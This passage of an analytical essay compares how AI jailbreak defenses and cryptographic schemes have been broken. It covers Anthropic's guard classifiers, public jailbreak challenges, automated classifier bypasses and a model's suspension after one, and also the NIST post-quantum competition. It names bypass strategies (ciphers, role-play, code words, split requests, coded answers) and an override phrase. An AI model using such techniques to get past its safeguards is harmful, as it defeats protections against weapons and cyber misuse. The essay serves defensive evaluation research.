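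The later version fixed both problems. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of users' ordinary requests than Claude did without classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It needed 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model. Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, and the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

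The 3,000 hours and the low overhead therefore come from different systems. Anthropic made this clear, but a reader who remembers only the headline figures could easily attribute both to one system. The 10,000 prompts included some designed to get around classifiers, but the evaluation was still static.

Anthropic wrote that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak and that someone might develop new techniques that beat them. It recommended using other defenses as well.

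### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet online. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed on all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, partly because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and innocent code words for dangerous chemicals.

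The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, slightly more than the early version had survived. The first bypass of the system came in less than a week.

Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. They learned immediately from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real product it could investigate users who kept triggering them. But a real attacker can spend longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

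Anthropic soon used such classifiers on its products. A safeguards plan it published by May 2025 combines classifiers that block answers in real time with more powerful ones that check for jailbreaks afterwards.

### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins by describing two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker can scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a harmless document and have the model reassemble them, so the input classifier never receives the request in one piece. An attacker can also get the model to answer in coded language. The output classifier receives only the answer, so it may miss that an innocent phrase stands for a chemical.

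These tricks also tend to make the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may get bad advice. But Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests somebody could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

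They made three changes:

- **Reading both sides.** An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request, which makes coded answers easier to recognize.
- **Two stages.** A cheap check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier.
- **A probe.** The cheap check in the final version uses numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer.

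The probe estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful as

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of the model's internal numbers for the current token, w holds a weight for each number, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the totals over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

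The table compares the older design with the three stages of development. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Users' queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
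| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

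The fortyfold cut in compute described in the abstract compares the final version with the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the design it replaced. Compared with that older design, the cut is about 29-fold. If the older design still added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, the final version would add less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Most of that improvement didn't come from the new design, because the version of the older design they tested refused only 0.073% of queries.

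Limited evidence suggests that the final version is harder to break. At the older design's rate, red teamers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and prizes also changed between versions, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

According to a footnote about the two-stage version, participants in the bounty program found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all of the program's questions. Experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results therefore don't show that more skilled attackers would fail.

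### What the UK's testers found

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries and OpenAI's GPT-5 input classifier for about $210. The attack had taken months to develop.

According to the post, Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist attackers with less skill, time and money. The tests on OpenAI's classifier used accounts exempt from bans, and OpenAI would probably ban an ordinary account that kept triggering its filter. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute withheld some details, and both companies have since added countermeasures.

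The main obstacle to developing the attack is therefore the months of expert work rather than the few hundred dollars. That would put off an amateur but not a government or a rich criminal group. Most of the work also has to be done only once, as it did for the enemy who worked out Kerckhoffs's cipher key. The institute thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough, and recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries.

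The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the later model. Computer Weekly describes this kind of progress as a rise from minutes to several hours. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

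The fortyfold rise comes from one pair of models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that protection varied greatly between companies and between kinds of request. More capable models also aren't automatically better protected. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, found that ability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards.

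Several hours is still a short time for a professional. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

### The release and suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. It offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to approved organizations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic relied largely on guard classifiers to make the public version safe. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on Fable's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

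Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests. Its classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the January paper, because a session can contain many queries, but users would notice the higher rate far more.

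Anthropic reported in its launch post that bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside tester had tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, the UK institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

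Fable stayed online for three days. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models and didn't explain the threat.

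The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find flaws in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

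Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a narrow jailbreak at most, which "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same, and that a rule of withdrawing products over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone.

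A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident." The source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official added that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level of Mythos.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line."

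Anthropic's later tests support its view of the harm. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also reports that all eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. An attacker gains almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable if a weaker model that anyone can use gives the same help.

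The officials still had a reasonable concern. The first demonstration of a bypass may not show the worst it can do, and nobody could be sure within a day that the same approach wouldn't also uncover flaws that only Fable could find. The classifiers also appear to have failed, though in a minor way, by letting Fable write exploit code. In July, Anthropic listed exploit development among the activities it wanted Fable's classifiers to block.

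Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on helping with cyberattacks was "bypassed within days." That is fair if any bypass counts. But Anthropic had written in its launch post that it expected some jailbreaks, and nobody had publicly shown a universal jailbreak, the kind the classifiers were mainly meant to prevent.

### The return in July

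The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that figure, like the ticket engineer's 99%, covers only a known attack.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This added to the "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic had already made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that weakens a classifier only slightly may get some of these requests past it, but not the dangerous ones.

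A wider margin makes the system safer but worse for honest users. Biologists were especially affected, since Fable had been passing most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described how the company had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier on new examples. The 2025 design was supposed to make such revisions quick, although this one still took several weeks.

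### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that it published in early July, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

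- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Reviewers can raise a rating when they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

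The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale within weeks of defending itself over the same finding. But the principle is sound, because a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability does little harm.

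Under this definition, when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe. Each severity rating may be correct when it is made, even as attackers' tools keep improving.

### The release hold of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

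This is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Models Anthropic had already released remained available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

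In June, Anthropic had called Fable's safeguards "robust enough for a general release." The hold doesn't necessarily contradict that, because each successful jailbreak can do more damage as a model becomes better at helping with attacks, so classifiers that were good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. The hold is stronger evidence of what Anthropic believes than another blog post, because delaying a product costs money.

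In early December 2026, guard classifiers were one of several protections on Anthropic's public models. The company also trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and monitored usage for signs of attack. Since June it had required 30 days of records for its most capable models so it could investigate jailbreaks its classifiers missed. The pause on new releases had no fixed end date.

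## How long the first fixes held, and how often defenses fail

Attackers beat most of the first fixes quickly, but nearly all are still in use in some form. The last row of the table adds Anthropic's guard classifiers, which came after simpler jailbreak filters.

| Defense | Date | Claim | Time to first bypass | In use in 2026? | Replaced or supplemented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling quotation marks | December 1998 | Very strong: "this protects everything" | None: the same article contains a bypass | Yes, in old code and inside some libraries | Parameterized queries |
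| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | 2000 | Moderate: secure until a program solves a hard AI problem | About 2 years at most | On some sites | Image grids, behavior scores, device checks |
| Bayesian spam filters | August 2002 | Strong, with conditions: "it's possible to stop spam" | 17 months | Yes, as part of larger filters | Sender reputation, authentication, frequent retraining |
| One-step adversarial training | 2014 | Modest: fewer errors | None: 17.9% of altered digits still fooled the network | Yes, with many steps | Many-step training |
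| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | Strong: one attack's success fell from 96% to under 1% | 8 months | No | Many-step adversarial training |
| Quotes or delimiters around untrusted text | September 2022 | Weak: a suggestion, later taught as "helpful" | Days | Yes, as one layer | Special training, detectors, limits on tools |
| Filters that block gibberish | September 2023 | Moderate: stops machine-made strings | About a month | Rarely on their own | Trained detectors |
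| Anthropic's guard classifiers | February 2025 | Moderate: makes universal jailbreaks much harder | Under a week | Yes, redesigned | Classifiers that read both sides, monitoring |

None of these defenses went much more than two years without a bypass, and five lasted about a month or less. But only defensive distillation has gone out of use. Programs still double quotation marks 28 years after the *Phrack* article, and mail providers still score the words in a message more than 20 years after the first successful attack on a Bayesian filter.

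### The missing denominator

Every defense in the table failed, but people write far more about defenses that fail than about ones that hold. The table also leaves out parameterized queries, a fix that has lasted, because most programmers adopted them only after escaping had failed.

Suppose companies deploy 1,000 new defenses, and attackers break 100 of them within five years. Researchers and journalists cover half of the broken defenses but only 1% of the 900 that held, since there is little to say about a defense that works. Someone who later collects the articles will find 50 failures and 9 successes and conclude that about 85% of defenses fail, when the true figure is 10%.

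Now suppose attackers had broken 600 of the 1,000. The collector would find 300 failures and 4 successes, or 99%. The true failure rate is six times as high, but the collection looks much the same. If f is the true failure rate, b the share of broken defenses that people write about, and s the share of sound ones, the collector's figure is

fb / [fb + (1 − f)s]

Nobody knows b or s for computer security, so nobody can work back from a list of famous failures to f.

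In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein makes the same complaint about a survey of failures among "provably secure" cryptosystems. The survey lists many failures, but it doesn't count those among other cryptosystems or give the total number of cryptosystems of each type.

The remedy is to choose the list of defenses before anyone knows which will fail. The re-test of the ICLR 2018 defenses came close because it covered nearly all of one conference's papers. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but cryptographers have a much longer list.

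### The NIST competition

Secure websites and messaging apps have long relied on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. In 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions for anyone to try to break. Researchers broke some within days. In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange (2020) count eight that researchers had attacked by the end of 2017.

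NIST also set a minimum level of security. Breaking a submission had to be at least as hard as finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher, which NIST estimated would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary computing steps. Bernstein counts a submission as broken if published research shows that its smallest proposed version falls below that level. Where the research is unclear, he counts the submission as unbroken. By November 2023 the totals were:

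| Group | Submissions | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken submissions. One attack on the signature scheme WalnutDSA took less than a second. The other 13 breaks rest on estimates, and some are impractical. For example, EMBLEM counts as broken even though an attack on it might take 2¹³⁶ steps, more than anyone could carry out.

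Bernstein helped design several of the submissions and is a persistent critic of NIST, but his count is easy to check because he names the attack behind every break. NIST's own list of first-round breaks includes all but three of his 21.

During the competition's first round, which lasted a little over a year, submissions were broken at a rate of about 28% a year. Over the next five years or so, the survivors were broken at about 6% a year. Surviving the first round was therefore good evidence that a design was sound, but a quarter of the designs that did so were broken later. The early rate isn't peculiar to this competition, since Bernstein cites an estimate, based on the 15 submissions to the contest that produced AES, that about a third of new designs are broken within 12 months.

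NIST's experts didn't lower the failure rate by choosing among the unbroken submissions. Researchers later broke 10 of the 28 that NIST kept and only 2 of the 20 that it dropped. Bernstein calculates that random selection would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favored fast designs, which may be less secure, or that attackers focused on the submissions it kept.

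The calculation treats each break as independent, which Bernstein concedes is unsafe. One paper accounts for four of the ten breaks and another for two, so the ten breaks come from six lines of attack. Both breaks among the 20 dropped designs come from one paper. Counting lines of attack instead of breaks gives six against one, which is much weaker evidence that NIST chose badly.

### Rainbow and SIKE

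Two of the later breaks came in 2022, more than four years after the designs became public. One broke Rainbow, by then one of NIST's three finalists for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Ward Beullens showed how to compute a user's secret key from the public one in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

SIKE let two computers agree on a secret key. NIST chose it for the fourth round of the competition, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a fast attack. A follow-up attack recovered a key for a much bigger version of SIKE in 11 seconds, so larger keys didn't help.

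Both designs had gone unbroken for longer than any defense in the first table, with experts trying to break them the whole time.

### HAWK

In 2022 NIST also asked for additional signature schemes. Forty entered the first round in 2023, according to NIST (2025), and nine, including HAWK, were left by May 2026.

HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points, in hundreds of dimensions. It starts with a very orderly lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation. An attacker who can work out how the disguised lattice matches the original can forge signatures.

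Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that knowing a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make HAWK far easier to attack, but they didn't have one. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model's work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher who was not a lattice specialist gave the model occasional guidance, mostly about managing the project.

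Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack cuts the number of steps needed to find a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, the two versions intended for real use. The reduction for HAWK-512 is a factor of about four trillion, which puts it well below the security level of AES-128. HAWK-512 is therefore broken by Bernstein's standard, although nobody could run an attack of 2¹⁰⁸ steps. The attack does work in practice on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on one large server.

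Anthropic showed HAWK's designers the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. They could have repaired it by doubling its parameters, but that would have made it too inefficient to compete. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the team had deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and gone "one step too far."

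Ducas also puts the model's contribution in context, noting that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly extends well-known tools.

That makes the attack less impressive as mathematics but more worrying for designers. HAWK probably survived for two years partly because few people had the time and knowledge to try every combination of known ideas. AI models have made that kind of search much easier, so a design that withstood two years of human review before 2026 may not last another two years.

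### The designs that became standards

In August 2024 NIST published three standards based on designs from the original 69:

- **ML-KEM**, formerly Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key.
- **ML-DSA**, formerly Dilithium, is a signature scheme.
- **SLH-DSA**, formerly SPHINCS+, is a signature scheme that doesn't rely on lattices.

Two more standards are in progress. The one for the signature scheme Falcon was still a draft in May 2026, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026). NIST has also chosen HQC as a second way to agree on keys, in case ML-KEM fails.

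Nobody has publicly broken any of the five designs in the nine years since their inventors submitted them. But NIST wouldn't standardize a design it knew to be broken, so a perfect record on the day of publication isn't evidence that the design is secure. Bernstein points out that this bias fades only as researchers get more time to look for attacks.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. For very large lattices, the attack takes far fewer steps than cryptographers had thought possible, but the two standards use much smaller ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Even older attacks, which need vastly less computation,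 are far from feasible.

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises users of NIST's post-quantum standards to do nothing for now, though he thinks cryptographers should reassess how strong the keys are. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in NIST's post-quantum standards.

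CIRG expects the lattice attack to improve and can't yet tell whether that will threaten the standards. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

### What carries over to AI defenses

The 48% failure rate does not apply directly to AI defenses, because cryptographers have an exact definition of failure. A signature scheme is supposed to prevent anyone from signing without the key, so an attacker can show that it fails by forging a signature. Anthropic's code forged one for HAWK-256, and the HAWK program submitted to NIST accepted it. Jailbreak tests have no such check, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the results can depend heavily on who or what judges the answers.

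Cryptographers also set a much higher standard: they call a design broken if an attack would take a billion years instead of the promised trillion. A jailbreak filter that lets through one attempt in a thousand would fail any comparable test, though it might still stop most of the people who try. Counting only the submissions with demonstrated attacks lowers the competition's failure rate from 48% to 29%.

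Other differences suggest that AI defenses should do worse. Rival experts had the full specification of every NIST submission and spent years looking for flaws, and designers knew to expect this when they entered. Most AI defenses get a few weeks of testing, often by the people who built them. Companies may keep the details of their filters private and change the filters without notice, so outsiders can't be sure that the filter they tested last month is still in use.

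AI developers may fail more often than cryptographers, who failed about half the time in the NIST figures, but those figures can't establish this because the two fields count different things as failures. The figures do show that many designs were broken within a year or so, even though the experts who submitted them expected determined attackers. Surviving public attack was also informative, since the yearly failure rate afterwards was about a fifth of what it had been.

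AI researchers could copy the competition's procedure more easily than its standard of proof. A conference or a government institute could list new defenses, with their claims and threat models, before outsiders attack them. It could then report what happened to each, including those that nobody had tried to break. CIRG has asked AI companies for part of such a record in cryptography, including "which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they devoted to each." Readers need to know the effort to distinguish a strong defense from one that attackers ignored.

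## Why the confidence was misplaced

Most of the people who overestimated these defenses knew their subject well, and some were leading experts. Each of five explanations fits several of the cases, but none fits them all.

### Testing against old attacks

Designers usually tested their defenses themselves, using attacks that already existed. Ten weeks before the *Phrack* article, Schneier (1998) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that anyone, expert or amateur, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break." He added that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis.

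The writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, but the idea is older. *Schneier's Law* quotes the mathematician Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of codebreaking seemed convinced he could invent an unbreakable cipher. Schneier argues that designers fail to break their own system, then treat that failure as evidence that nobody can.

A reader's comment under Schneier's post gives the example of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised a scheme that he thought even governments couldn't crack. Years later he found it in several textbooks as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

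In their 2019 guidelines for testing defenses against adversarial examples, Carlini and colleagues explain why designers easily mistake a failed attack for proof that a defense works. The attack may have failed because somebody ran it badly, but a designer who has spent months on the defense tends to credit the defense. Existing attacks also come with settings that earlier researchers tuned against earlier defenses, so they may need retuning to work against a new one. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defense once it is finished.

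Some simple checks can expose a badly run attack. If the attacker is allowed to change an image more, the attack should succeed more often, and with very large changes the classifier should do no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist as a pass-fail test, because a useless defense could satisfy every item. Some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry's adversarial training, don't satisfy them all.

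They also see almost no point in testing a defense only against attackers who don't know about it. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in their re-test of ten detectors to show that some detectors failed even then. They regret not saying so explicitly, and they discourage other researchers from citing the paper to justify such tests.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) measured how common poor testing is. They chose 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences, all of which used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls. In 90% of the papers, at least some of the data didn't represent real conditions. In 73%, the researchers trained their system with information it wouldn't have in practice. More than half had a weak threat model, and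 more than half tested only in the laboratory. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the pitfall instances the reviewers found.

To show how much one pitfall can matter, Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google's store. One of its most useful clues had been a Google Play web address, so it had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from. Harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one, so overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, and a designer who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

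The 30 papers weren't a random sample, and most of them weren't about the kinds of defense in the five cases. But the authors who replied to Arp and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied acknowledged an average of 2.77 pitfalls in their own work.

Some of the same researchers later studied work on language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 relevant papers from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The papers discussed 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them. The two studies used different lists of pitfalls, so comparing them can't establish whether testing got better or worse. Nasr and colleagues, who re-tested twelve language model defenses, think it got worse. They note that designers commonly reuse fixed sets of old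 jailbreaks, or run a general attack such as GCG without adapting it.

Rainbow and SIKE were broken after rival cryptographers had spent years inventing new attacks on both, so reliance on old attacks doesn't explain those failures. A defense can also turn out to work after weak testing. The main results reported for Progent, which checks an AI agent's actions against fixed rules, came from a fixed set of injections. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found that Progent cut the success rate of such injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That was one handwritten attack on one small model, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

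### Treating the symptom

In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that the network carried its control signals on the same channel as people's voices, so the whistle worked as a command. AT&T could change the tones or make them more complicated, but it couldn't stop this kind of fraud until it moved the control signals to a separate channel.

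Several first fixes, like changing the tones, left the underlying weakness in place. Doubling quotation marks dealt with one character but still mixed visitors' text with commands. Filters for gibberish blocked one style of jailbreak. Defensive distillation hid the gradients that attackers followed but didn't correct the network's errors. David C is wary of blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

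Treating a symptom inspires confidence because the fix passes the most obvious test, which is to try the same attack again. If an engineer changes the tone and the whistle stops working, for example, the problem looks solved.

Spam doesn't fit this explanation. One root cause of spam is that sending email costs almost nothing. Gates's plan to charge senders would have addressed that cause but was never widely adopted, while filters and sender reputation worked without addressing it.

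Designers can also distinguish a symptom from a cause much more easily after someone has broken the defense. Papernot and colleagues thought that distillation addressed the cause of adversarial examples, until an adaptive attack showed otherwise. A designer told only that fixes should address causes may sincerely believe that the current fix does.

### The attacker's advantage

A defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson, illustrates this with an attacker called Paddy and a defender called Brian. Paddy finds one bug a year. Brian does ten million hours of testing a year and finds 100,000 bugs, but there are so many in total that the chance he has found Paddy's is only 10%. After ten years Brian will have found it, but by then Paddy will have found nine more.

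This argument depends on a large supply of bugs. If programmers use parameterized queries everywhere, Paddy can't simply look for the next input that somebody forgot to escape.

Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites Anthropic's results for injections against coding agents that used Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual rate is lower, which suggests that some targets are much harder than others.

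*The worst truism in information security* objects that defenders can do a lot without closing every gap. They can isolate parts of a system so that an attacker has to combine several flaws, and scramble stored passwords so that a stolen file is less useful. They can also detect a break-in early and limit the damage.

Attackers also need a reason to break a defense. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), Apruzzese and colleagues found no concrete evidence that any real intruder had used gradients to evade a detection system. Intruders can try simpler changes that require no knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that few people would profit from making a self-driving car misread a road sign. Defenses against adversarial examples still fell quickly because researchers had their own reasons to break them.

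The attacker's advantage helps explain why defenses fail, but it doesn't explain why their designers expected them to hold, since security engineers have known about it for decades. It also applies to every defense, so it can't explain why SIKE was broken while ML-KEM, another way to agree on a secret key, hasn't been.

### Rewards for new defenses

A researcher who spends months failing to break a defense has useful evidence that it works, but may have trouble publishing the result. New defenses and successful attacks are easier to publish, so readers seldom learn which defenses have survived a serious attempt to break them.

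Counts of published papers support only part of this explanation. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Among papers from security conferences and journals, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defenses, so security researchers don't seem to favor new defenses over successful attacks. Papers from the big machine-learning conferences were slightly more often about defenses, with 82 attack papers for every 100 defense papers at NeurIPS, 84 at ICML and 95 at ICLR.

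The totals depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while one on defenses with proofs cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Zhang also didn't count failed attacks separately, so the figures can't show how many go unpublished.

Zhang argues that reviewers hold defenses to a stricter standard than attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) agrees, and suggests that after so many broken defenses, a new defense against adversarial examples has to be almost perfect to get published. That standard could encourage overconfidence, because a designer who honestly reports a modest improvement may find it harder to publish than one who reports near-total success against weak attacks.

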